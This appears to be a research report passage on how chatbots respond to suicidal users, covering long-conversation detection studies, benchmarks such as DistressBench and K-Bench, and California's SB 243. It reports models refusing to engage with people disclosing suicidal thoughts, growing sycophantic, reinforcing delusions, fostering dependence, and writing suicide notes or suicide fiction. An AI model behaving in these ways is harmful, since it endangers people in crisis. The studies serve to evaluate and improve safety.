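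OpenAI has since moved towards intervention, especially for teenagers. In September 2025 it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent. *OpenAI balances teen safety, privacy and age prediction in AI*, a newsletter article, describes contacting the police in such cases as a last resort. For adults OpenAI has added Trusted Contact, but under its April 2026 policy statement it still notifies the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk to other people. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help themselves.

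OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, and the announcement concerned violence and weapons, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI has begun to refer adults at risk of suicide. Even if all the referrals had been for suicide risk, they would cover a tiny fraction of the more than a million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

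Trusted Contact is the best compromise so far because the user agrees to it in advance and a friend's phone call does much less harm than a police visit if the alarm is false. But it doesn't cover adults who have named nobody. If one of them tells ChatGPT that they are about to act, they will get a referral and perhaps a good conversation. For this small group, the case for calling an ambulance seems stronger than the case for privacy, provided a human reviewer confirms that the plan is explicit and immediate. OpenAI would need to tell users about such a rule beforehand and publish how often it called an ambulance and how often the call was a mistake.

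## Risk that builds up over long and separate conversations

A helpline, a parent or a trusted contact can help only if the chatbot notices that something is wrong, and people often reveal it a little at a time. Someone might mention bad sleep while asking for a recipe, ask a week later how to get out of a friend's birthday, and after a month write that they are tired of everything. Together these messages would worry a friend, but a chatbot that judged each one alone would probably answer the requests without noticing the risk.

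Long conversations make the problem worse because an early disclosure becomes a smaller part of the text with every message. A 30-word remark about wanting to die makes up 3% of a 1,000-word conversation but 0.05% of a 60,000-word one. The model can still use the remark, but the latest messages are usually more relevant to what it writes next.

The model also adapts to the user's tone, because it continues the conversation it has been given. After two hours of resigned messages, a resigned reply fits better than a blunt question about suicide. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models became more sycophantic as the conversational context grew.

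A harmless-looking request, such as one for a goodbye letter, can also take its meaning from something the user wrote days before. If the user has opened a new chat since then, the model doesn't receive the earlier message unless the app passes it on.

### The same remarks, together or spread out

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, measured how AI assistants respond when a user reveals distress gradually. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as answering a friend or cooking with what is in the cupboard. They then added five remarks that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the remarks concerned withdrawal from others, concentration, appetite, motivation and sleep. The user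 made either all five remarks in the last message or one in every fifth message.

Each of the three problems was presented at three levels of severity, which gave nine scenarios. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. The table shows how often the reply to the last message met their standard, and how often it suggested any support.

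| Model | Met the standard, together | Met the standard, spread out | Suggested support, together | Suggested support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

Only one of the support workers, in one scenario, would have accepted a weaker reply when the remarks were spread out. But Grok failed to acknowledge the distress in 57% of conversations with spread-out remarks, compared with 1% when the remarks appeared together.

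Scoring only the last reply may exaggerate the drop. A model that suggested seeing a doctor after the second remark could reasonably leave out that advice after the fifth, but it would still fail. However, the scripted user never responded to any suggestion of help, which would give a support worker a reason to repeat it. Peart and colleagues ran the models through an API, without reasoning or the safeguards of the finished apps. None of the remarks mentioned a plan to die, so the results apply more to the weeks before an emergency than to the emergency itself.

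In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight five-message conversations in which the risk of suicide rises to an emergency, and entered them in the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. A panel of experts decided the latest acceptable message for a chatbot to recommend suitable help from other people, and human raters judged whether each chatbot had done so by then.

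The chatbots did so in 12 of 24 cases in an ordinary continuous chat, and in 10 of 24 when each message arrived alone in a new chat. When the researchers gathered all the messages into one prompt and asked the model to consider them together, the figure rose to 21 of 24. The ordinary chat contained the same disclosures, so the models had the information but often failed to act on it. The gathered prompt differed from the ordinary chat in several ways, including the explicit instruction, and Liu and colleagues can't tell which difference helped. The increase was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT. The conversations were only five messages long, so a model may fail to combine a user's disclosures even when the chat is too short for length to be a problem.

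### Detection after 200 turns

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much larger test that covered only recognition. The researchers preregistered it, fixing their plan before they collected the results. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, at different depths in five real psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. The deepest came after 200 speaker turns, or about 100 exchanges. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The models produced 1.4 million outputs.

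The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flags that are correct) and recall (R, the share of suicidal statements that get a flag):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Clinicians identifying suicidal statements had an average F1 score of 0.86 at the start of a transcript and the same average after 200 turns. Someone who catches 86 of 100 suicidal statements and wrongly flags 14 others would get that score. In every model family, the models' scores fell as the transcript went on. Larger and newer models did better, but their scores also fell.

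Even at 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored above the clinicians, although their lead had shrunk. But the models had been told to look for suicidal ideation, whereas a chatbot helping with an essay has to notice it unprompted. A fall in F1 also doesn't show whether a model is missing more suicidal statements or raising more false alarms, and a miss is much worse for a suicidal user.

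People may also be poor at adding up risk over months, despite the clinicians' steady scores. Peart and colleagues cite a British analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact, although many had known risk factors such as self-harm.

Kalinich and colleagues then tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The content of the conversation, not only its length, explained the changes in F1. F1 fell most after adversarial text, which is written to undermine a model's behaviour. Ending every chat after a fixed number of messages would therefore cut off many harmless conversations and miss some short dangerous ones.

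Repeating the original instructions worked better. In therapy conversations it raised the median F1 by 0.12 and recovered 89% of what the models had lost. After adversarial text it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered 38%. Dividing each gain by its recovery rate suggests losses of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21. In the therapy conversations, the models had evidently kept most of their ability to recognise suicidal ideation, but the instruction to look for it had lost much of its influence. A company could cheaply repeat its safety rules to the model at intervals during a long chat, without the user seeing them, though this would help less after adversarial text, which damages detection more.

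### Replies that change the next message

All these tests fixed the user's words in advance. In a real conversation, the chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next. A depressed user might write that everything is hopeless, receive a reply that treats withdrawing from friends as understandable, feel understood, and withdraw further. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test designed to look for such feedback loops.

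They created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance, closeness or admiration for their suffering. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the conversations on 13 measures of mental health risk, including poor responses to self-harm, excessive agreement and encouragement of dependence.

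On average, concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as the conversations went on. It rose more steeply for users with mania or psychosis than for depressed users, and earlier when users wanted closeness or admiration. Replies to depressed users did more to enable self-harm when those users romanticised their suffering. The risk followed one of four patterns: it stayed low, climbed gradually, jumped after the first exchange and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A chatbot can therefore recover from a bad start, and testing a single reply cannot show whether a conversation is recovering or getting worse.

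Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. For instance, a chatbot that becomes more distant to discourage dependence might seem dismissive. Their evidence for this is modest, because most of the risks rose and fell together. A single scale from good to harmful replies accounted for 62% of the variation across the 13 measures, and the next most important pattern accounted for only 9%.

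The conversations had at most ten exchanges, so they were much shorter than the ones in the lawsuits. The model that played the users was instructed to stress-test the chatbot, so some of the increase may have come from simulated users pressing harder with each message. That model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also scored as the safest of the nine chatbots, and it may have tested a copy of itself less harshly. Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok, but all nine are now old.

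### What happens inside a model

A model that recognises suicidal ideation can still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues examined why some models turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts without asking for anything dangerous. They gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts about suicide or self-harm, and three of the models refused to engage with a noticeable share of them. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused most often, turning away 21% to 28% of the posts depending on their source.

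A language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany a particular behaviour. Goel and colleagues looked for a pattern that accompanies refusals of dangerous requests in general, and used no examples about suicide to find it. In the two open models that refused most, the same pattern predicted which suicidal disclosures the model would meet with a refusal. Weakening the pattern made these refusals much rarer, so it seems to help cause them. The two kinds of refusal therefore appear to share part of a mechanism, though this doesn't prove that the model mistakes a cry for help for a dangerous request.

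The models refused less often after the intervention, but more of their replies to Reddit posts had at least one problem. The share rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama 3.1. The models also engaged more with the person but mentioned the risk of suicide less often.

Labeling the suicidal content of the Reddit posts for the models didn't make any model's replies significantly safer either, and four models' replies became riskier. In reply to other posts, one model recommended far more unreliable or irrelevant sources of help when given labels. The researchers had more success with a written protocol, developed with clinicians, on how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and connect them with support. It reduced the share of risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, 2% to 3% of the replies to Reddit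 posts had a problem, compared with 18% to 64% without either.

Training should therefore teach a model to separate a request for dangerous help from the disclosure around it, which is also the aim of safe completion, and what a good reply to the disclosure contains. Rewarding the model for refusing less often is not enough. However, most of the models tested were small, and they answered single posts that people had written for other people. Goel and several of the same colleagues also designed the original scoring system, which a language model applied, so the protocol may score better than it would under someone else's system.

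### Notes that carry a warning forward

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are not part of the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

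If someone discloses suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question on Thursday, the note lets ChatGPT take the disclosure into account when it answers. OpenAI says it also trained ChatGPT to use this context. In *Risk and Refusal*, a label alone did not make replies safer, which suggests that this training matters at least as much as the note.

OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm conversations by 50% within long single conversations. It reports a 39% improvement across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gives no baseline rates, so it is unclear exactly what these percentages mean.

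If the share of safe replies grew by half, it might have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It could not have started above 67%, because the result would then exceed 100%, so at least a third of the replies in these tests would have been unsafe before the update. Likewise, at least 28% would have been unsafe in the tests across conversations. If OpenAI means 50 percentage points, at least half of the replies in long conversations were unsafe before the update. If it means that unsafe replies fell by half, the change could be as small as from 2% to 1%, but this reading is the least likely because OpenAI says it measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. As in October 2025, the tests used difficult cases, not ordinary conversations.

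OpenAI also had the notes themselves assessed. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most notes contained a trivial slip, or that about one note in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect. A note that attributed a friend's suicide attempt to the user would make ChatGPT cautious with the wrong person, and one that left out an attempt would give false reassurance. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

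### When to raise a crisis again

Safety summaries are meant to make ChatGPT more careful when a new danger appears. A separate question is whether a chatbot should mention last week's crisis when the user returns to ask about a train timetable. Min and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. They used at least six months of chatbot history from each of 22 donors to build 1,584 simulated users who differed in tone and health knowledge. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with the assistant. In most of the 14,256 simulations, a crisis involving suicidal ideation, self-harm or anxiety came halfway through.

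The assistant gave openly bad advice in only about 2% of the later sessions, but it often left out support that clinicians expected. After a crisis of suicidal ideation, the omission rate was 59% if the user never returned to the subject and 31% if the user did. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. It had a memory of the crisis but seems to have depended on the user to bring it up, which is a poor approach for someone who already feels like a burden. Some of the omissions may have been tactful, though, because a friend wouldn't ask about suicide in every conversation.

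The assistant also mistimed its advice. Advice counted as premature if it suited a later stage of recovery than the user had reached, such as pushing long-term plans on someone who was still struggling to calm down. In sessions about the crisis, excluding the most acute moments, 7.4% of the advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches. The rate was highest, at 18.4%, when the user's recovery had stalled. For users who had recovered enough from suicidal ideation to make longer-term plans but did not mention the crisis again, about a quarter of the advice was still meant for an earlier stage.

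The user's tone made a small difference to how often the assistant gave advice. It gave advice in 65% of its turns with upset users and 69% to 73% with other users, because it asked upset users more questions and offered them more affirmation. That may be good listening, but it also means two people with the same needs could get different help because of how they write.

These findings all come from simulations with one fairly small model, Gemma 4, and Min and colleagues did not measure anyone's wellbeing. They do not recommend that chatbots intervene more by default, because a check-in can also be an unwanted reminder. Once the immediate danger has passed, a chatbot could avoid some unwanted reminders by asking whether and when the user would like it to return to the subject. The user could refuse, and if they agreed, the later question would feel less like surveillance.

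Any such follow-up requires the company to keep a record that someone was suicidal. Min and colleagues cite research showing that chat histories reveal more than users intend, and that the risk is greater for women and people with poor access to medical care. A record of a suicidal crisis could hurt someone in a custody dispute or a job application. It can also outlast the company that made it, as adult users of Character.AI are learning in the bankruptcy sale.

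Deleting the notes early reduces this risk and may make users only slightly less safe. Adam Raine's four alleged suicide attempts all happened in the three weeks before his death, so notes kept for a month would have covered them, though not the months of disclosures before. OpenAI has not said how many days it keeps a safety summary. In its announcement, it also did not mention whether users can read, correct or delete the notes.

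## Simulated crises and clinical scoring: what the tests of 2026 found

It would be unethical to send suicidal people to a chatbot to see whether it makes things worse. In 2026, several teams instead had language models or clinicians play people in crisis, and scored the chatbots' replies against standards that clinicians had helped write. The results suggest that leading chatbots now rarely encourage suicide outright, but the studies differ considerably on how good the chatbots' help is.

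### Less encouragement, but still help with fiction and notes

On August 31, 2026, Transluce published a test of 77 variants of models that eight developers had released since May 2024. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations using 157 invented users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many designed to be difficult cases. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and Transluce included the rest on a more exploratory basis.

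OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic. According to Axios' *Study*, the two companies scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. This is better than inventing users from the clinical literature alone, but the patterns only describe people whose messages the scans picked up.

Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and connected users with human support more often than older ones did. The newest models also reinforced delusions or mania less often, in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies had withdrawn the oldest models from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and its results for GPT-4o may differ from what Adam Raine saw.

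Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when the details suggested the story was about the user. Some also helped with farewell notes and other preparations for death. Axios reports that most models were too willing to do all of this even when the user's distress should have been apparent. In its own summary, Transluce is milder about notes and preparations. It describes them as the few remaining cases of direct help, and fiction as the more persistent problem.

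Axios also reports that models increasingly combine help and harm in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply a suicide note. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the note without that advice, but the user still gets the note. A test that only counts crisis referrals would pass this reply.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at detecting distress behind such a task. During the research, a friend showed her some suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. This anecdote shows that the behaviour occurs outside simulations, but not how common it is.

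Google responded that Gemini continues to improve and that the company applies the same research-backed approach to AI as to its other crisis support. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work to do. Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they can improve, and cited its training and classifiers. In Axios' story, none of the companies said what they would do about fiction or farewell notes.

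OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their APIs with their consumer apps. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. In RAND's test, by contrast, Claude's app was much safer than its API on the most dangerous questions about methods. This may be because a filter can recognise such a question from one message. It is much harder to build a filter that recognises a suicide note written as a short story.

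### DistressBench and the recognition-action gap

A reply can contain nothing harmful and still give a suicidal person too little help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 25 models. The researchers work at Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI developers.

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in English. Of these, 299 have a single message from the user and nearly all the others have three. For each conversation, a clinician edited a list of things a good reply should do, starting from a language model's draft, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models then judged whether the chatbot's last reply met each criterion, with the majority deciding. The score *S* is the share of the total weight that the reply earned:

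S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *ℓ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a man writes that he is thinking of suicide and mentions that his sister lives nearby. An invented list for that conversation might look like this.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the suicidal thoughts | Identification | 10 | Yes |
| Responds with warmth | Compassion | 5 | Yes |
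| Contains nothing harmful | Harmless response | 5 | Yes |
| Helps him get through the next hour | De-escalation | 10 | Yes |
| Names a crisis line | Resources | 10 | Yes |
| Suggests that he contact his sister now | Resources | 10 | No |

The reply scores 40 of 50 points, or 80%. It also counts towards the recognition-action gap, the share of recognised crises in which the reply misses at least one criterion about resources. Rein and colleagues count a crisis as recognised only if the reply meets every identification criterion. If a model recognises eight crises out of ten and misses a resource criterion in three of those eight, its gap is 3/8, or 37.5%.

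Across all 25 models, replies recognised the crisis in 36,337 conversations but left out at least one resource the clinician wanted in 12,824 of them, a gap of 35.3%. The gap ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. It excludes crises that a model failed to recognise, which is arguably a worse failure. Each model was run three times on 713 suitable conversations, for a total of about 53,500 runs. Replies fully recognised the crisis and included every resource the clinician wanted in only about 44% of these runs.

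Rein and colleagues examined 200 random conversations from the gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to a person, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route represent about 2% of recognised crises. In most of the others, the advice was incomplete or too general. Press coverage was more alarming and did not separate missing a resource from offering no help. In Time, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

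The best model earned 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Reference replies by clinicians earned 98.7%, which mainly shows that a reply can satisfy nearly all the criteria at once. This score is not a fair measure of how well people perform, because the clinicians could see the criteria while they revised the replies, most of which a language model had drafted.

The models did much better at avoiding bad content than at taking useful steps.

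| What the criteria measure | Median model | Best model on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating the chatbot's limits | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The lowest score, for disclaimers, is the least worrying. The program that drafted the criteria made a disclaimer one of the criteria in every list, so clinicians may not have thought every conversation needed one. The de-escalation score matters more, because a suicidal crisis can pass within hours if someone helps the person through it.

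Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to write better replies. They showed 22 of the models their own reply and one that met a criterion they had failed, and asked which was better. For 85% of the lost scoring weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion once it had seen the criterion, but did not otherwise prefer that reply. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from a different standard of what a good reply contains, which training could change. When replies left out resources, 39.4% of the models' written explanations defended the omission, but this is weaker evidence because a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what caused it.

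Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so the result deserves some caution, although Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick came last and a panel of entirely different judges gave almost the same ranking. Reply length is a bigger problem, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved the model from first to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a helpline and writing a safety plan also take words.

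One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that only checks for harmful content would have counted every empty reply as safe.

### Why K-Bench gives higher scores

The leading models scored above 95 out of 100 in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026). *K-Bench* tested 125 configurations of 33 models. A configuration is a model with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting. Each configuration went through the same 200 invented cases in conversations of up to 20 turns. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and 40 involved no risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11.

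K-Bench's scores don't contradict DistressBench's, because the two tests measure different things. K-Bench's overall score includes supportive conversation, cultural competence and other skills on which nearly all the models did well. Much of a DistressBench score depends on whether the reply takes the specific steps that the clinician wanted in that conversation. A model also has up to 20 turns to gather information in K-Bench, whereas DistressBench scores one reply after at most a few messages.

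The tests also differ in how they score unfinished conversations. If a K-Bench conversation ended before the model reached safety planning or a referral, the judge marked those items as not applicable and left them out of the score. A model that met eight equally weighted criteria but ran out of turns before the last two would score 8 out of 8 on K-Bench, but 8 out of 10 on a test that required all ten. The rule avoids penalizing a model for the length limit, but the score can then omit the steps that connect a suicidal person with help.

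K-Bench's separate scores look more like those of DistressBench. The configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for risk exploration, with a range of 22.1 to 93.1. Risk exploration means asking about such things as how immediate the danger is and what protects the person. A model that responds kindly but never finds out whether the user has a plan can therefore still get a high overall score.

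More reasoning did not help on average. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of configurations that differed only in how much the model reasoned before replying. More reasoning raised the risk score in 9 pairs and lowered it in 21, by an average of 0.58 points. The uncertainty intervals included zero, so this is not good evidence that reasoning makes replies worse. The effect varied by model. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose by 4.59 points and Grok 4.3's fell by 4.60.

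Telling models to behave therapeutically also had little effect on average, but it raised one weak model's score by almost 18 points. A small developer using a cheap model could gain a lot from a careful system prompt, provided it tests the prompt on that model.

### VERA-MH and mPACT

VERA-MH, a test from the American mental health company Spring Health, scores asking about suicide as a separate skill. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe 100 simulated users, who each have two conversations with the chatbot. Clinicians chose a mix of 30% at high risk, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk. Including users at no risk can reveal a chatbot that treats every sad message as a crisis.

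Another language model rates each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, talks supportively and respects the limits of AI. It answers up to 35 narrow questions, starting with the most serious failures, and the first failure it finds on a point determines the rating for that point. Developers can therefore see which behaviour lowered the rating, but later failures on the same point go unrecorded.

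VERA-MH also marks down replies that give resources in an overwhelming or poorly targeted way. A long reply that scores well on DistressBench could lose marks on VERA-MH, and it isn't obvious which standard is better for a frightened person.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that six clinicians checked an earlier version with ten simulated users. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another and the judging model scored 0.81 against their consensus. This is good agreement, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the same rating form, so clinicians elsewhere might apply the standard differently.

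mPACT, which mpathic (2026) launched in May, puts trained people in the user's place. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long, and trained psychologists held the conversations with six models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. A psychologist can hint at risk in ways that a language model playing a user might not think of. The models handled explicit risk fairly well, but almost all struggled when the signs were subtle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was notable for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

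GeekWire reports that in mpathic's test with human users, the models often recognised distress but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. This fits the recognition-action gap. Leading AI companies pay mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest both in finding problems and in staying on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

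### The failure that tests measure least

None of these tests was built around invitations to return, method information and suicide notes. The table shows the closest thing each one measures.

| Test | Invitation to return | Method information | Help with a suicide note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | The opposite behaviour: connecting users with people | Facilitating suicide | Farewell notes, suicide fiction and other preparation |
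| DistressBench | Emotional dependency, in a small separate set | Harmful content | No separate score |
| K-Bench | Autonomy and boundaries | No separate score | No separate score |
| VERA-MH | Encouraging reliance on AI, replacing human support | Harmful content, in the same rating as reliance on AI | No separate score |
| mPACT | No separate score | Harmful replies | No separate score |

Researchers have the most evidence on method information because they can also test it with single questions. Transluce's study is the main source on suicide notes. Invitations to return are the least measured, at least in general-purpose chatbots. The tests of companion apps measured how often chatbots displaced human connection but covered few products.

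The tests are limited partly because each conversation stands alone. VERA-MH's simulated users have no history with the chatbot, K-Bench's have one session, and most of DistressBench's write three messages. None of them can come back the next day, so a chatbot could get a perfect score on all three tests and still become a user's only confidant over several months.

In DistressBench's separate set of longer tests, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a small Gemini model and tried to make it fail. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, including emotional dependency in 10. The results show that a model that passes conventional tests of refusal can fail in this way. They provide little evidence of how often dependency develops in ordinary use, because the set covered only one model and the testers were looking for failures.

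These tests also miss failures in the app around the model. VERA-MH, for example, ignores pop-ups and any transfer to a human. A test of the model alone would also miss the parental alerts that never arrived when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens, and could have given every reply in those conversations full marks. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some of those conversations went on for an hour.

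### How far to trust the scores

Simulated users do not always behave like people. Belli and colleagues' early simulated users wrote several well-formed paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so they instructed later versions to match the character's way of speaking and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the conversations mixed ratings for realism and for how well they conveyed the intended level of risk.

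Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how realistic the simulated suicidal patients were. A real suicidal person may be drunk, send three words and disappear for an hour, or deny everything after a blunt question.

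Real transcripts avoid part of this problem. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, a test of how models respond to messages from real conversations in which chatbots and users reinforced each other's delusions. The same approach could work for conversations about suicide, but people would have to agree to share some of their most private messages, and relatives would have to decide for those who have died. The user's messages in a transcript are also fixed, as they are in the scripted tests.

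In K-Bench, the judging model matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. These figures don't show that the model is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus is usually more accurate than one clinician's answer. Suppose three clinicians each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two will agree about 75% of the time, but the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A model with the same 85% accuracy and independent errors would match that majority about 81% of the time, so it would look more consistent than the clinicians despite being no more accurate.

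K-Bench also used GPT-4o both to play the patients and to judge the replies. If GPT-4o fails to detect the danger in an indirect hint, it may neither write such hints as a patient nor penalise a chatbot for missing them. The clinicians rated only conversations that already existed, so their ratings can't show that such hints were left out.

In K-Bench, clinicians agreed less often on the severity of suicide risk than on any of the other three risks, with two clinicians giving the same rating in 65.7% of comparisons. Many of the disagreements across the four risks were between "high" and "imminent", which is the difference between booking an appointment and calling an ambulance. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark which turns in a conversation were unsafe, but dropped the measure because agreement was close to chance (about 0.03). Clinicians can therefore agree fairly well that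 a final reply was poor but disagree about where the conversation went wrong.

A test also becomes less useful if companies train their models on it. VERA-MH is fully public, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on it. K-Bench keeps its conversations and scoring examples private, so outsiders can verify less. DistressBench sensibly publishes half of its conversations and withholds the rest, because a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it in training. A company that writes its own test, as OpenAI did with MentalHealthBench, also influences which failures count.

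No test has yet linked its scores to what happens to real people. Vowels and colleagues did not measure whether anyone sought help or felt better, and Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their score tracks clinicians' overall view of a reply. This leaves partly unresolved the disagreement in DistressBench, where clinicians wanted more specific resources and the models often preferred replies without them. The clinicians are more likely to be right, but nobody has shown that suicidal users who receive those resources are more likely to contact another person.

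## California's companion chatbot law and the rules that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The day he signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

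ArcaMax reports that the industry group TechNet opposed SB 243, while child safety groups withdrew their support because of "industry-friendly exemptions". The head of Common Sense Media called the bill "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

### Whether ChatGPT is a companion

The final text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Character.AI and Replika clearly fit this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it.

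The law exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity, research or technical help. That exemption may not cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used for chemistry homework and then confided in. Video game characters are exempt only if they cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, so a game developer who builds a talkative character on another company's model may also have to comply.

CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example in its report on the law. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Anthropic's protocol for Claude doesn't mention the law, but much of its wording is close to the statute's, including a notice that the service may not suit minors. A company could still dispute what "social needs" means, and a court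 would then have to decide.

### What SB 243 requires

| Duty | Users it protects | Failure it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Everyone | Method information, probably suicide notes |
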